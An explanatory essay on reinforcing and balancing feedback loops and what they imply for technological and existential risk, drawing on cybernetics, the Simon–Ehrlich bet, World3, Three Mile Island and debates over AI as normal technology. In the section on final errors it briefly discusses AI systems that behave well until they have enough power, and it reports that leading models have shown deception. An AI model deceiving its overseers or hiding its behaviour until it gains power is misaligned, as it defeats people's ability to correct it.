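# Feedback loops that stabilise or amplify risk in complex socio-technical systems

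## How feedback loops make a risk grow or shrink

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in one thing eventually produces a further change in the same thing. People who study large-scale dangers use the idea to ask whether a growing danger will lead to changes that reduce it or make it grow further.

A bank run is a feedback loop that amplifies risk. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only a little as cash. If a rumour that the bank is in trouble leads some depositors to withdraw their money, the cash shrinks, the remaining depositors have more reason to worry, and more of them withdraw. These withdrawals can make the rumour true even if it was false at first. A household thermostat has the opposite effect. As Norbert Wiener explained in *Cybernetics* (1948), it increases the flow of fuel when the room is colder than the setting and cuts the flow when the room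 is hotter, so each departure from the setting triggers a response that counteracts it.

The bank run is a reinforcing loop, in which a change causes further change in the same direction. The thermostat is a balancing loop, in which a change causes a push in the opposite direction. These loops are also called positive and negative feedback, but the terms don't mean good and bad. Positive feedback can be harmful, as in a bank run, or helpful, as with interest on savings. Negative feedback can be harmful too. *The Second Cybernetics* (Maruyama, 1963) cites economists who had argued that raising the incomes of the poor was useless, because the poor would have more children and sink back to their old standard of living. If those economists had been right, a balancing loop would have been keeping people in poverty.

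Most loops have more than two links, and Maruyama gave a rule for classifying them. A link is negative if a rise in one thing lowers the next. A loop with an odd number of negative links is balancing, and one with an even number is reinforcing. In a growing city, for example, more people leave more garbage, garbage breeds bacteria, bacteria cause disease, and disease reduces the population. Only the last link is negative, so the loop is balancing. But more people also bring modernisation, which brings sanitation, which reduces bacteria and so disease. That loop has two negative links (sanitation lowers bacteria, and disease lowers population), so it is reinforcing and the population grows further. Both loops operate at once, and their relative strength determines how the population changes.

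Two things can rise together without forming a feedback loop. In another of Maruyama's examples, an ironworks and a toolmaker buy from each other, but each has plenty of other suppliers and customers, so neither's output depends on the other's. When a shipyard opens nearby, both expand solely because of it.

### How much comes back

Whether a reinforcing loop is dangerous depends on how much of a change returns after each trip round it. That fraction is the feedback factor, *f*. Suppose a rumour leads depositors to withdraw £1 million, and the sight of this leads others to withdraw half as much, and the sight of *that* leads to half as much again. Here *f* is 0.5, and the total in millions is

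1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …

The sum, *G*, is the gain, which is the total change divided by the change that would have occurred without feedback. The terms after the leading 1 add up to *f* times the whole sum, so *G* = 1 + *fG*, which rearranges to *G* = 1/(1 − *f*). The table shows the running total for several values of *f*.

| *f* | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | Final total (*G*) |
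|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 2.95 | 4.57 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | none |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 32.15 | none |

With *f* = −0.5 the loop is balancing and removes a third of the original disturbance. A reinforcing loop with *f* below 1 amplifies a shock and then settles, because each pass adds less than the one before. With *f* = 0.8, the disturbance grows to five times its original size and then, for practical purposes, stops growing. People often use "positive feedback" to mean "runaway", which Roe (2009) calls a misconception in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback analysis in the earth sciences.

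At *f* = 1 each pass adds as much as the last, and the total grows for as long as the loop keeps running. Above 1 each pass adds more than the last. The formula fails here, giving −5 for *f* = 1.2, because the step *G* = 1 + *fG* is valid only if the total *G* is finite. Nothing real grows without limit, and Roe argues that some process missing from the model must eventually intervene and produce a new equilibrium. In a bank run, for example, withdrawals stop when the deposits run out.

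Reinforcing loops can also amplify a disturbance more together than their separate effects suggest. Roe gives the example of two feedbacks that would multiply a disturbance by 1.5 and 2 on their own. Together they multiply it by 6, not the 2.5 you would get by adding the two amplifications, because each loop amplifies what the other has already amplified. Feedback factors add, but gains don't. The factors here are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6, so the combined gain is 1/(1 − 5/6) = 6. A society could therefore contain several reinforcing loops that each look modest when studied alone, and be much closer to *f* = 1 than any single study would suggest.

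A high gain also slows recovery. In Roe's simple model, recovery time is proportional to *G*, so a system with *f* = 0.8 takes five times as long to recover from a shock as it would without the loop. A second shock is then more likely to arrive before the system has recovered from the first.

Measuring the strength of a feedback requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Climate scientists can make this estimate roughly. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) puts the warming from doubled carbon dioxide at about 1.2°C without feedbacks and at 2 to 4.5°C with them, which implies an *f* between 0.41 and 0.73. The closer *f* is to 1, the more a small error in it matters. Nobody has an equally clean no-feedback baseline for a banking system or an arms race. Roe warns that gains measured against different baselines are not comparable, so any figure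 for the strength of a social feedback should be reported with its baseline.

### When the correction comes late

Balancing loops make a system safe if they act in time. The delay in a loop is the time between a change and the response it provokes, and a long enough delay can make the correction itself cause problems.

Let *x* be the gap between a room's temperature and its setting, and suppose the heating system corrects slightly too hard, by 1.2 times the gap at each step:

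*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2*x*(*t*)

Starting from 1 degree too warm, the gap goes to −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008. The room overshoots a little and settles almost at once. Now let the thermostat work from a reading one step old:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2*x*(*t*−1)

If the first two readings are both 1, the next value is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, as before. The room is now slightly too cold, but the thermostat is still using the old reading of 1, so it cools the room by another 1.2 degrees, taking the gap to −1.4. The next correction uses the reading of −0.2 and is far too weak, leaving the gap at −1.16. The two after that use the readings of −1.4 and −1.16, and they raise the gap to 0.52 and then 1.91. The swings keep widening, by roughly a tenth per step on average.

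Both rules have a correction strength of 1.2, so the difference in their results comes from the age of the information. This kind of rule settles at any strength between 0 and 2 without the delay, but only below 1 with a one-step delay. The two remedies are faster information and a gentler response. At a strength of 0.3, the delayed rule runs 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.19, 0.07 and is close to zero by the sixth value.

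Wiener reached a similar limit for a device that does nothing except delay its input. The feedback may subtract at most 1 times the output, and beyond that the oscillations grow. The series for *G* shows why. With *f* = −1.2 the running total goes 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and never converges, so when each response waits for the previous one the gain formula holds only for *f* between −1 and 1. (Roe's version of the formula allows much stronger balancing loops, because it treats any lag in the feedback as short compared with the response time of the whole system.)

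Sometimes neither remedy is enough and the loop needs a different design. Wiener's example is a ship that steers by gyrocompass. If the steering engine turns the rudder at a speed proportional to the error in the ship's course, no amount of feedback from the compass will hold the ship steady. Adding a second loop that measures the rudder's angle solves the problem, because the system then adjusts for the correction already under way.

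An organisation's own decisions can cause large swings in employment. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, a 1989 speech, Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled that managers at General Electric could not understand why their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half their staff. They blamed the business cycle. Forrester learned how the company made hiring and inventory decisions, worked through the consequences week by week in a notebook, and found that employment could swing even if customers' orders never changed. Lane and Sterman (2011), in *Jay Wright Forrester*, a biographical chapter, stress that each manager along the chain acted sensibly on the information available. Long delays in production and shipping turned those sensible decisions into persistent cycles.

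### From one loop to another

Few systems stay under the control of a single loop. Suppose a rumour spreads through a town, and each week the share of people who have heard it, *x*, grows by 0.5*x*(1 − *x*). The factor *x* creates a reinforcing loop, because everyone who hears the rumour can pass it on, while (1 − *x*) creates a balancing loop, because fewer people are left to tell. The share grows by about half a percentage point a week when 1 per cent of the town has heard the rumour, 12.5 points at 50 per cent, and only 4.5 points at 90 per cent. Plotted over time, *x* follows an S-shaped curve.

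Each additional person who has heard the rumour speeds up its spread until the halfway mark, and slows it down after that. Loop dominance shifts from the reinforcing loop to the balancing one, even though the rule stays the same and nothing outside the system interferes. Maruyama described a similar shift in business, where investment builds capital and capital pays for more investment, until profits grow large enough for income tax to slow the growth. Lane and Sterman note that such shifts can arise from within a system only if it is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not simply proportional to causes.

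An S-curve flattens over time, but whether that is reassuring depends on the cause. An epidemic, for example, can end because people changed their behaviour or because too few people were left to infect.

Dominance can also pass from the stabilising loop to the reinforcing one. Suppose a bank can repay a fifth of its deposits from cash and must sell loans at a loss to repay any more. If withdrawals reach 15 per cent and pause, the bank has paid everyone who asked, which gives the remaining depositors a reason to stay. At 25 per cent, losses on the loans are reducing what is left to repay them, so they have reason to withdraw too. The tipping point is somewhere between these two levels, and beyond it the reinforcing loop carries the system to a new state without further outside pushing. This means *f* depends on the state of the system, and the tipping point is where it rises above 1. *Notes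 on a catastrophe* (Roe and Baker, 2010) is about the textbook case, which comes from climate science. Ice reflects sunlight, which cools the planet and makes more ice, and this loop might be able to tip the whole Earth into glaciation.

The final disturbance that pushes a system past a tipping point can be tiny, and removing it afterwards may have no effect. For example, retracting a rumour does not reopen a bank that has already failed. How far the system moves after the tipping point depends on where the next balancing loop takes hold, which may be close by or very far away.

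When several feedback loops interact, intuition becomes a poor guide to a measure's effects. In *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, Forrester (2009) describes adding a free and perfectly effective job-training programme to a computer model of a city, after which unemployment rose. In the model, businesses stopped doing their own training, some of the newly skilled workers returned to the unskilled pool, and the programme's publicity drew in unemployed people from elsewhere. A real city might behave differently, but the model shows how other feedback loops can outweigh the benefits of a measure that works exactly as intended.

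### Where the ideas come from

Feedback devices are much older than any theory of them. Roe mentions float valves in Greek and Roman water clocks and governors in seventeenth-century mills, and credits the abstract concept to Harold Black, a telephone engineer who sketched it on a page of the *New York Times* in 1927. Wiener, a mathematician, came to it through wartime work on predicting the paths of enemy aircraft. The predictor was not a success, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to see purposeful behaviour in general as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener's 1948 book applied this idea to animals and machines under the name of cybernetics. Maruyama thought the new field had focused too much on balancing loops, and wrote the 1963 paper to draw attention to "deviation-amplifying" processes. Maruyama recalled in 1987 that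 ten American journals rejected the paper before *American Scientist* accepted it. Forrester had moved from radar controls and early computers to MIT's new management school in 1956. There the General Electric notebook grew into system dynamics, a method of simulating companies, cities and eventually the world economy as networks of loops and delays.

### From loops to catastrophe

Socio-technical systems, such as air travel or banking, consist of people, institutions and machines that depend on one another. Danger in them can build at very different speeds. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts a mistake in an AI-run power grid that blacks out a whole society with slow erosion, such as the growth of political polarisation through social media. Slow erosion is harder to notice than a blackout, so it may go a long way before anyone responds, and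 this kind of delay causes trouble.

Researchers describe danger over time using the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before it. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, a society that reaches the start of a year intact has a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe during that year. Balancing loops can lower this rate as people respond to warnings, and reinforcing loops can raise it. The worst outcome at issue is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Unlike a bank failure, it leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

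People disagree about what feedback loops imply for the chance of such a catastrophe from advanced technology. Some argue that societies correct themselves, because rising danger causes alarm, which leads to rules, repairs and caution that reduce the danger. Others argue that risk amplifies itself, because competition, haste and growing technical power reinforce one another faster than societies can correct them. Still others argue that we know too little about the strengths and delays of these loops to predict the outcome.

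## The case that societies correct dangerous errors

People who expect societies to correct themselves accept that new technologies will do harm, but think balancing loops are usually strong enough to stop a danger from growing out of control. The economist Julian Simon attributed the correction to prices, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky to trial and error, and the philosopher Karl Popper to open criticism. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have extended the argument to AI.

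### Scarcity, prices and invention

Simon set out the price mechanism in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). When a raw material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less and recycle more, miners a reason to look for new deposits, and inventors a reason to find a substitute. These responses lower demand or raise supply, so the price falls again. The "ultimate resource" is people's capacity to invent and adapt, which is why Simon thought a growing population brought solutions as well as extra demand.

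Simon also believed that shortages usually leave people better off than if the shortages had never happened. A simple balancing loop can shrink a price rise but can't turn it into a lasting fall, so Simon's claim holds only because inventions outlast the shortages that prompted them. For example, engineers who have learned to send telephone calls through glass fibre still know how when copper becomes cheap again.

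Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, had described a similar process in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). Thomas Malthus had argued that the food supply limits population, and Boserup argued that population also changes the food supply by changing how people farm. Where land is plentiful, farmers burn a patch of forest, plant in the ash for a year or two, and then leave the land for 20 years or more to recover. As their numbers grow, they return sooner, until they plant every year or even several times a year. This takes more weeding and manuring, and often a plough where a digging stick used to be enough. The correction feeds more people, but Boserup thought it often yielded less food per hour of work, which would explain why farmers who knew about intensive methods put off using them.

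### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 Simon offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, and let any challenger choose the materials and the date. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted. Ehrlich expected population growth to deplete the planet's resources and push prices up (Marketplace, 2025).

Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet covered $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices, or $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real prices of all five metals fell. According to Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, Ehrlich owed Simon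 $576.07, so the real price of the basket had dropped by about 58 per cent.

The bet refuted the forecast that rapid population growth would make these metals more expensive within ten years, but it is much weaker evidence for Simon's explanation. Some changes during the decade fit his explanation well, such as telephone companies switching from copper to glass fibre and drinks makers from tin to aluminium. However, metals were expensive in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, a recession soon cut demand, and a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Five prices over one decade are too little data to show how much each of these causes contributed.

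The starting date also mattered. Economists who reran the bet over other ten-year windows since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Delay may be part of the reason. A new mine takes years to open, so the extra supply that a high price prompts can arrive after demand has eased. Prices then swing, and the winner depends on where in the swing the decade begins.

Even so, the share of bets won is weak evidence of the long-run trend. Suppose a price rises by 10 per cent in three decades out of four and halves in the fourth. Someone betting on higher prices would win three times out of four, yet the price would fall by a third every 40 years. The ten-year windows also overlap. Two that start a year apart share nine years, so a century contains only about ten independent tests.

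In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined, arguing that the list described people's surroundings and not their welfare. The price mechanism works less well for problems like warming than for shortages of commodities. The owner of a copper mine profits from a copper shortage, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so warming does not automatically raise a price that rewards people for preventing it. Governments have to create the incentive to prevent harms like warming and the thinning of the ozone layer.

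### Trial and error instead of foresight

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) compares two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience means keeping the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. Wildavsky thought governments relied too heavily on anticipation, because they rarely know in advance which dangers are real.

Suppose experts list 20 possible hazards, only one of which is real, but cannot tell which. With enough money to guard against four, they have a one-in-five chance of guarding against the real one. They would have no chance if the list had missed the real danger. The same money spent on hospitals, engineers and emergency reserves would be of some use whichever danger arrived. The weakness of this approach is speed, since developing a vaccine, for example, takes time even when there is enough money.

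Wildavsky also argued that the things that make people safer also endanger them. A drug that cures most patients may poison a few. If a regulator bans it, those few are safe, but the patients it would have cured are not, and nobody can identify them. Extra safety equipment in a nuclear plant adds parts that can fail and that workers must inspect in radioactive areas. Precautions also cost money, and Wildavsky thought that wealth itself protects people. Economists have since built this idea into models in which richer societies buy more safety.

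For these reasons Wildavsky preferred running many small, varied trials and learning from the failures, much as the aviation industry has learnt from crashes. He still saw a place for anticipation where people understand both the danger and its remedy. More cautious writers disagree with him partly about how often people have that understanding.

### Criticism and the growth of knowledge

People can learn from a failed trial only if someone admits that it failed. Popper thought that people can never prove a theory true but can discover that it is false, so knowledge grows when they propose solutions and then look hard for mistakes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he applied this to politics. He argued that people should ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than ask who should rule. He thought the great merit of democracy was that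 citizens can remove a government without bloodshed.

Popper favoured small reforms over the redesign of a whole society because people can compare the result of a single change with what the government promised. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, and officials who have committed themselves fully to the plan have a strong motive to silence complaints.

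Criticism can also catch an error before anyone acts on it. Popper pointed out that an animal with a mistaken expectation may die of it, whereas people can put the expectation into words, criticise it and discard it without being harmed. For example, an engineer who finds a flaw in the drawings of a bridge can correct it before anyone crosses the bridge. Criticism is most valuable when a trial could be fatal, but it only catches flaws that people can find without running the trial.

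David Deutsch, a physicist who builds on Popper, gives the most general version of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge. Every solution creates new problems, but each can be solved. Stopping progress would therefore not make a society safe, because unforeseen problems would still arise and a society that had stopped learning would be less able to solve them.

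Deutsch argues only that a solution is possible, which gives no reason to expect it before the damage is done. Popper had argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. If that is right, nobody can know in advance whether a solution to a new danger will come in time.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton University, argue that societies will have time to correct dangerous errors with AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform economies, but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

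Their main reason is that a new method has little effect until people build products with it, adopt them and reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric generator until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Nearly 40 years passed after Thomas Edison's first central generating station before electricity showed up clearly in productivity figures.

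Danger slows adoption further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could master chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better driving allows more driving and so more data, but theirs took over two decades because they could not risk many crashes. A tool from the software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made.

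If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow institutions can keep up as long as they respond faster than harmful uses spread. They exclude military AI from the argument and describe what they think is the median outcome, not a certainty. They recommend a policy of resilience, in much the same sense as Wildavsky's, that includes early warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for infrastructure. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few systems whose flaws attackers could exploit everywhere at once.

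In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the wisest pieces written about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted that jobs would change slowly but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

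Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from computer security. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They expect trouble again, especially for hospitals, schools and power grids with weak defences.

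In a conference talk in July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that an autonomous agent with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70 per cent of tasks, or might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A company can safely give the consistent agent the tasks it always gets right, but the unpredictable one needs constant checking. Across roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that an agent could for now be general-purpose, fully automated or suited to high-stakes work, but not all three. This gives careful organisations a reason to delay deploying agents, but does not stop careless ones from going ahead.

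In the talk, Narayanan also narrowed the original thesis, defending it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 2025 essay had said that the argument for slow impact would apply however fast AI methods improved. Narayanan still doubts that any laboratory breakthrough would put everyone out of work at once, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

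Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how close AI is to automating its own research by giving agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and they did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors then read what the agents had written and rejected both attempts. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for AI models. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written work.

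Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that other bottlenecks might slow progress even if agents overcame these weaknesses. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When that share becomes 100 times faster, the whole becomes about 2 times faster if *p* is 50 per cent, 9 times if it is 90 per cent, and 50 times if it is 99 per cent. The argument is therefore more reassuring the larger the share of research that resists automation, but nobody has measured that share well.

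Narayanan has also become less comfortable about how well prepared societies are. His slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still counted institutions as an important source of stability, but said that they need serious reform and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

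### What self-correction requires

All of these arguments depend on four conditions, and correction fails if any one of them is not met. Someone must notice the harm, and someone able to reduce it must have a reason to do so. The response must come before the harm grows too large for it to control. The society must also survive the error still able to respond.

The table applies the conditions to metal shortages and to two technologies that Narayanan and Kapoor compare.

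| Condition | Metal shortages | Self-driving cars | Social media feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Prices rise | Crashes are visible and fairly easy to trace to the product | Researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds cause |
| Someone has a reason to act | Buyers save money and miners earn it | Companies can lose their licences and reputations | Rivals push one another towards more recommended content |
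| The response is quick enough | Often late, but substitutes help | Regulators can suspend a licence | Regulators have been slow |
| The error is survivable | Yes | Yes, for society as a whole | So far, though damage may build up unnoticed |

Self-driving cars support the case that societies correct dangerous errors. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a stronger safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference, though they compare only four companies. They concede that such correction has worked badly for social media, and they expect the same for some uses of AI.

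### When the first error is final

Trial and error fails if the first error leaves nobody able to learn from it. The philosopher Robert Goodin raised this objection to nuclear power in 1980, and it is the main objection to relying on self-correction against existential catastrophe. A long record of recovery does little to answer it, because only a society that has survived all its past mistakes can look back on them.

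Wildavsky argued that trial without error is impossible. People learn much of what they know about a technology's dangers by using it, so requiring proof of safety beforehand would forbid almost everything new and leave in place old dangers that the new technology might have reduced. Small, scattered trials are safer than they look, because each failure stays local and people can learn from it how to avoid a larger one.

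This is a good answer for most drugs and machines. It is weaker for a technology that nobody can try on a small scale, or one that behaves differently on a large scale. Caution and boldness also risk different kinds of harm when extinction is possible. People can usually still get a benefit that caution has delayed, unless some other catastrophe strikes first, which is what worries Deutsch.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI would get the chance to make a final error without making many smaller ones first. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

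That reply assumes that a system's behaviour when the stakes are low predicts its behaviour when they are high. The assumption would fail for a system that behaved well only until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help catch deception, and that further defences protect against serious harm.

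Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the argument that even a small chance of extinction justifies drastic restrictions. They point out that estimates of that chance differ by orders of magnitude and are not based on any record of similar events. Restrictions could create new dangers by concentrating power in a few hands. But an error that caused extinction would be just as hard to survive however uncertain its probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a large enough company might destroy civilisation along with itself. They propose spreading power widely and building strong defences in advance, though in the May 2026 essay they call governments' efforts to build such defences so far "underwhelming".

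## The case that risks feed on themselves

Some dangers, as they grow, reduce a society's ability to respond to them, by delaying warnings or weakening the people who would act on those warnings. This strengthens the reinforcing loop and weakens the balancing one. Hyman Minsky thought finance worked like this, because calm markets encourage borrowing that later destabilises them. Arms races can follow a similar pattern, since each side's weapons give the other a reason to build more. The broader case also draws on studies of natural resources, industrial accidents and AI.

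### Overshoot in *The Limits to Growth*

In the early 1970s Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at MIT used Forrester's methods to build World3, a computer model of the world economy. Their book *The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented 12 scenarios from 1900 to 2100. Nebel, Kling and colleagues explain in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) that the model links population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive its growth. A larger population produces more births, with a delay of 15 to 30 years, and more industrial capital pays for more investment. Limited farmland and resources counteract this growth.

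In the best-known scenario, the "standard run", the economy grows beyond what the planet can support, and then output, food and population fall, a pattern called overshoot and collapse. Growth and a late warning would be enough to cause repeated swings, like the temperature in a room with a badly designed thermostat. For a collapse, overuse must also damage the resource itself.

Suppose herders share a pasture that can feed 100 animals. They let the herd grow by 20 per cent a year until a report shows more animals than the pasture can feed, and then they cut it by 20 per cent a year. Each report is a year old, so the herd passes 100 before they find out. The table starts from a herd of 80 in year 0 and shows how many animals the pasture can feed, first if overgrazing does no lasting damage, then if each surplus animal destroys enough grass each year to lower that number permanently by 0.2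 or 0.5.

| Year | Herd | Capacity, no damage | Capacity, damage of 0.2 | Capacity, damage of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 115 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 138 | 100 | 97 | 92 |
| 4 | 111 | 100 | 89 | 69 |
| 5 | 88 | 100 | 84 | 49 |
| 6 | 71 | 100 | 83 | 29 |

By year 6 the herders have halved the herd from its peak. That is enough in the first two cases, but in the third, 71 animals are grazing land that can feed 29. The herders keep cutting, and by year 8 they have 45 animals and no pasture. The herd is the same size in all three cases until year 6, so nobody could tell the cases apart by counting animals.

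The same problem affects attempts to check World3 against history. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found in 2008 that 30 years of data fitted the standard run best, and reached the same conclusion in 2012. Gaya Herrington then compared newer data with four scenarios from the model's 2004 version, and summarised the results in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). Two scenarios fitted best, and the one in which the world stabilises fitted worst. Of the two best, one doubles the available resources, which removes the pressure to change and leads to a collapse from pollution. The other assumes extraordinary technological progress and ends in a moderate decline, because the technology costs so much that too little is left for farming, health and education.

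The data supported the model's account of growth. But the two best-fitting scenarios, one a collapse and the other a moderate decline, hardly diverge before 2020, so Herrington could not say which one the world was following.

Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit about 50 years of data. This reduced the total error by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. The new version still projects a collapse in the coming decade, with higher peaks that arrive a few years later. It fits industrial output and pollution much better than the standard run does, but food and resources slightly worse, and its error for human welfare is twice as large.

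None of these comparisons tests the part of the model that produces the collapse. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) point out that World3's assumptions about non-renewable resources and persistent pollution are hard to check against available data. Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in for resources, but consumption measures how fast people use fuel rather than how much is left.

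Economists attacked the model from the start. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that Forrester's approach amounted to "measurement without data". Others, like Simon, argued that the MIT team had underrated prices and human ingenuity, and Simon's winning bet gives this objection some support. The doubled-resources scenario is a partial answer, because the crisis there comes from pollution, which usually has no market price that could serve as a warning. The team also presented its scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, which many critics overlooked. But World3's results still depend on its designers' assumptions about how quickly technology would improve and how much it would cost, so running the model cannot settle an argument about those assumptions.

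### Accidents that follow from the design

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified machinery as another source of self-amplifying danger. He argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often.

The dangerous designs combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear power plant has both features. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but so loosely coupled that a crisis in one department rarely disrupts the others.

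Testing cannot remove the danger, because failures can combine in too many ways. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible groups of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, but engineers can't check them all to find the dangerous ones.

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Heat built up in the reactor's cooling system and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and within about 15 seconds of the first pumps stopping, cooling water was escaping.

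The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light only showed whether the valve had received an electrical signal to open. They had no direct gauge of the water level around the reactor core, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls pressure. The two levels normally rise and fall together. But as the pressure dropped, steam formed in the cooling system and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half the core melted.

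Maruyama's rule shows how the operators' correction made things worse. In normal conditions, losing water lowers the gauge reading, and a lower reading leads operators to add water. Only the second link is negative, so the loop is balancing. Once steam had formed, losing water raised the reading. Both links were then negative, which made the loop reinforcing, and the operators' usual response to a high reading drained the reactor further.

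Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and he thought no organisation could provide both. Like Wildavsky, he thought extra safety devices could make matters worse, and the relief valve at Three Mile Island was a safety device. He recommended giving up nuclear power and weapons, but keeping and improving technologies such as air travel.

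Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. They studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control centres and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier's flight deck, crews launch and land planes in quick succession in a very small space. The researchers found that crews trained constantly and that several people checked each step. They also found that crews worked under strict control at some times and were free to improvise at others. Officers gave orders in routine work, but in an emergency decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor could stop a landing.

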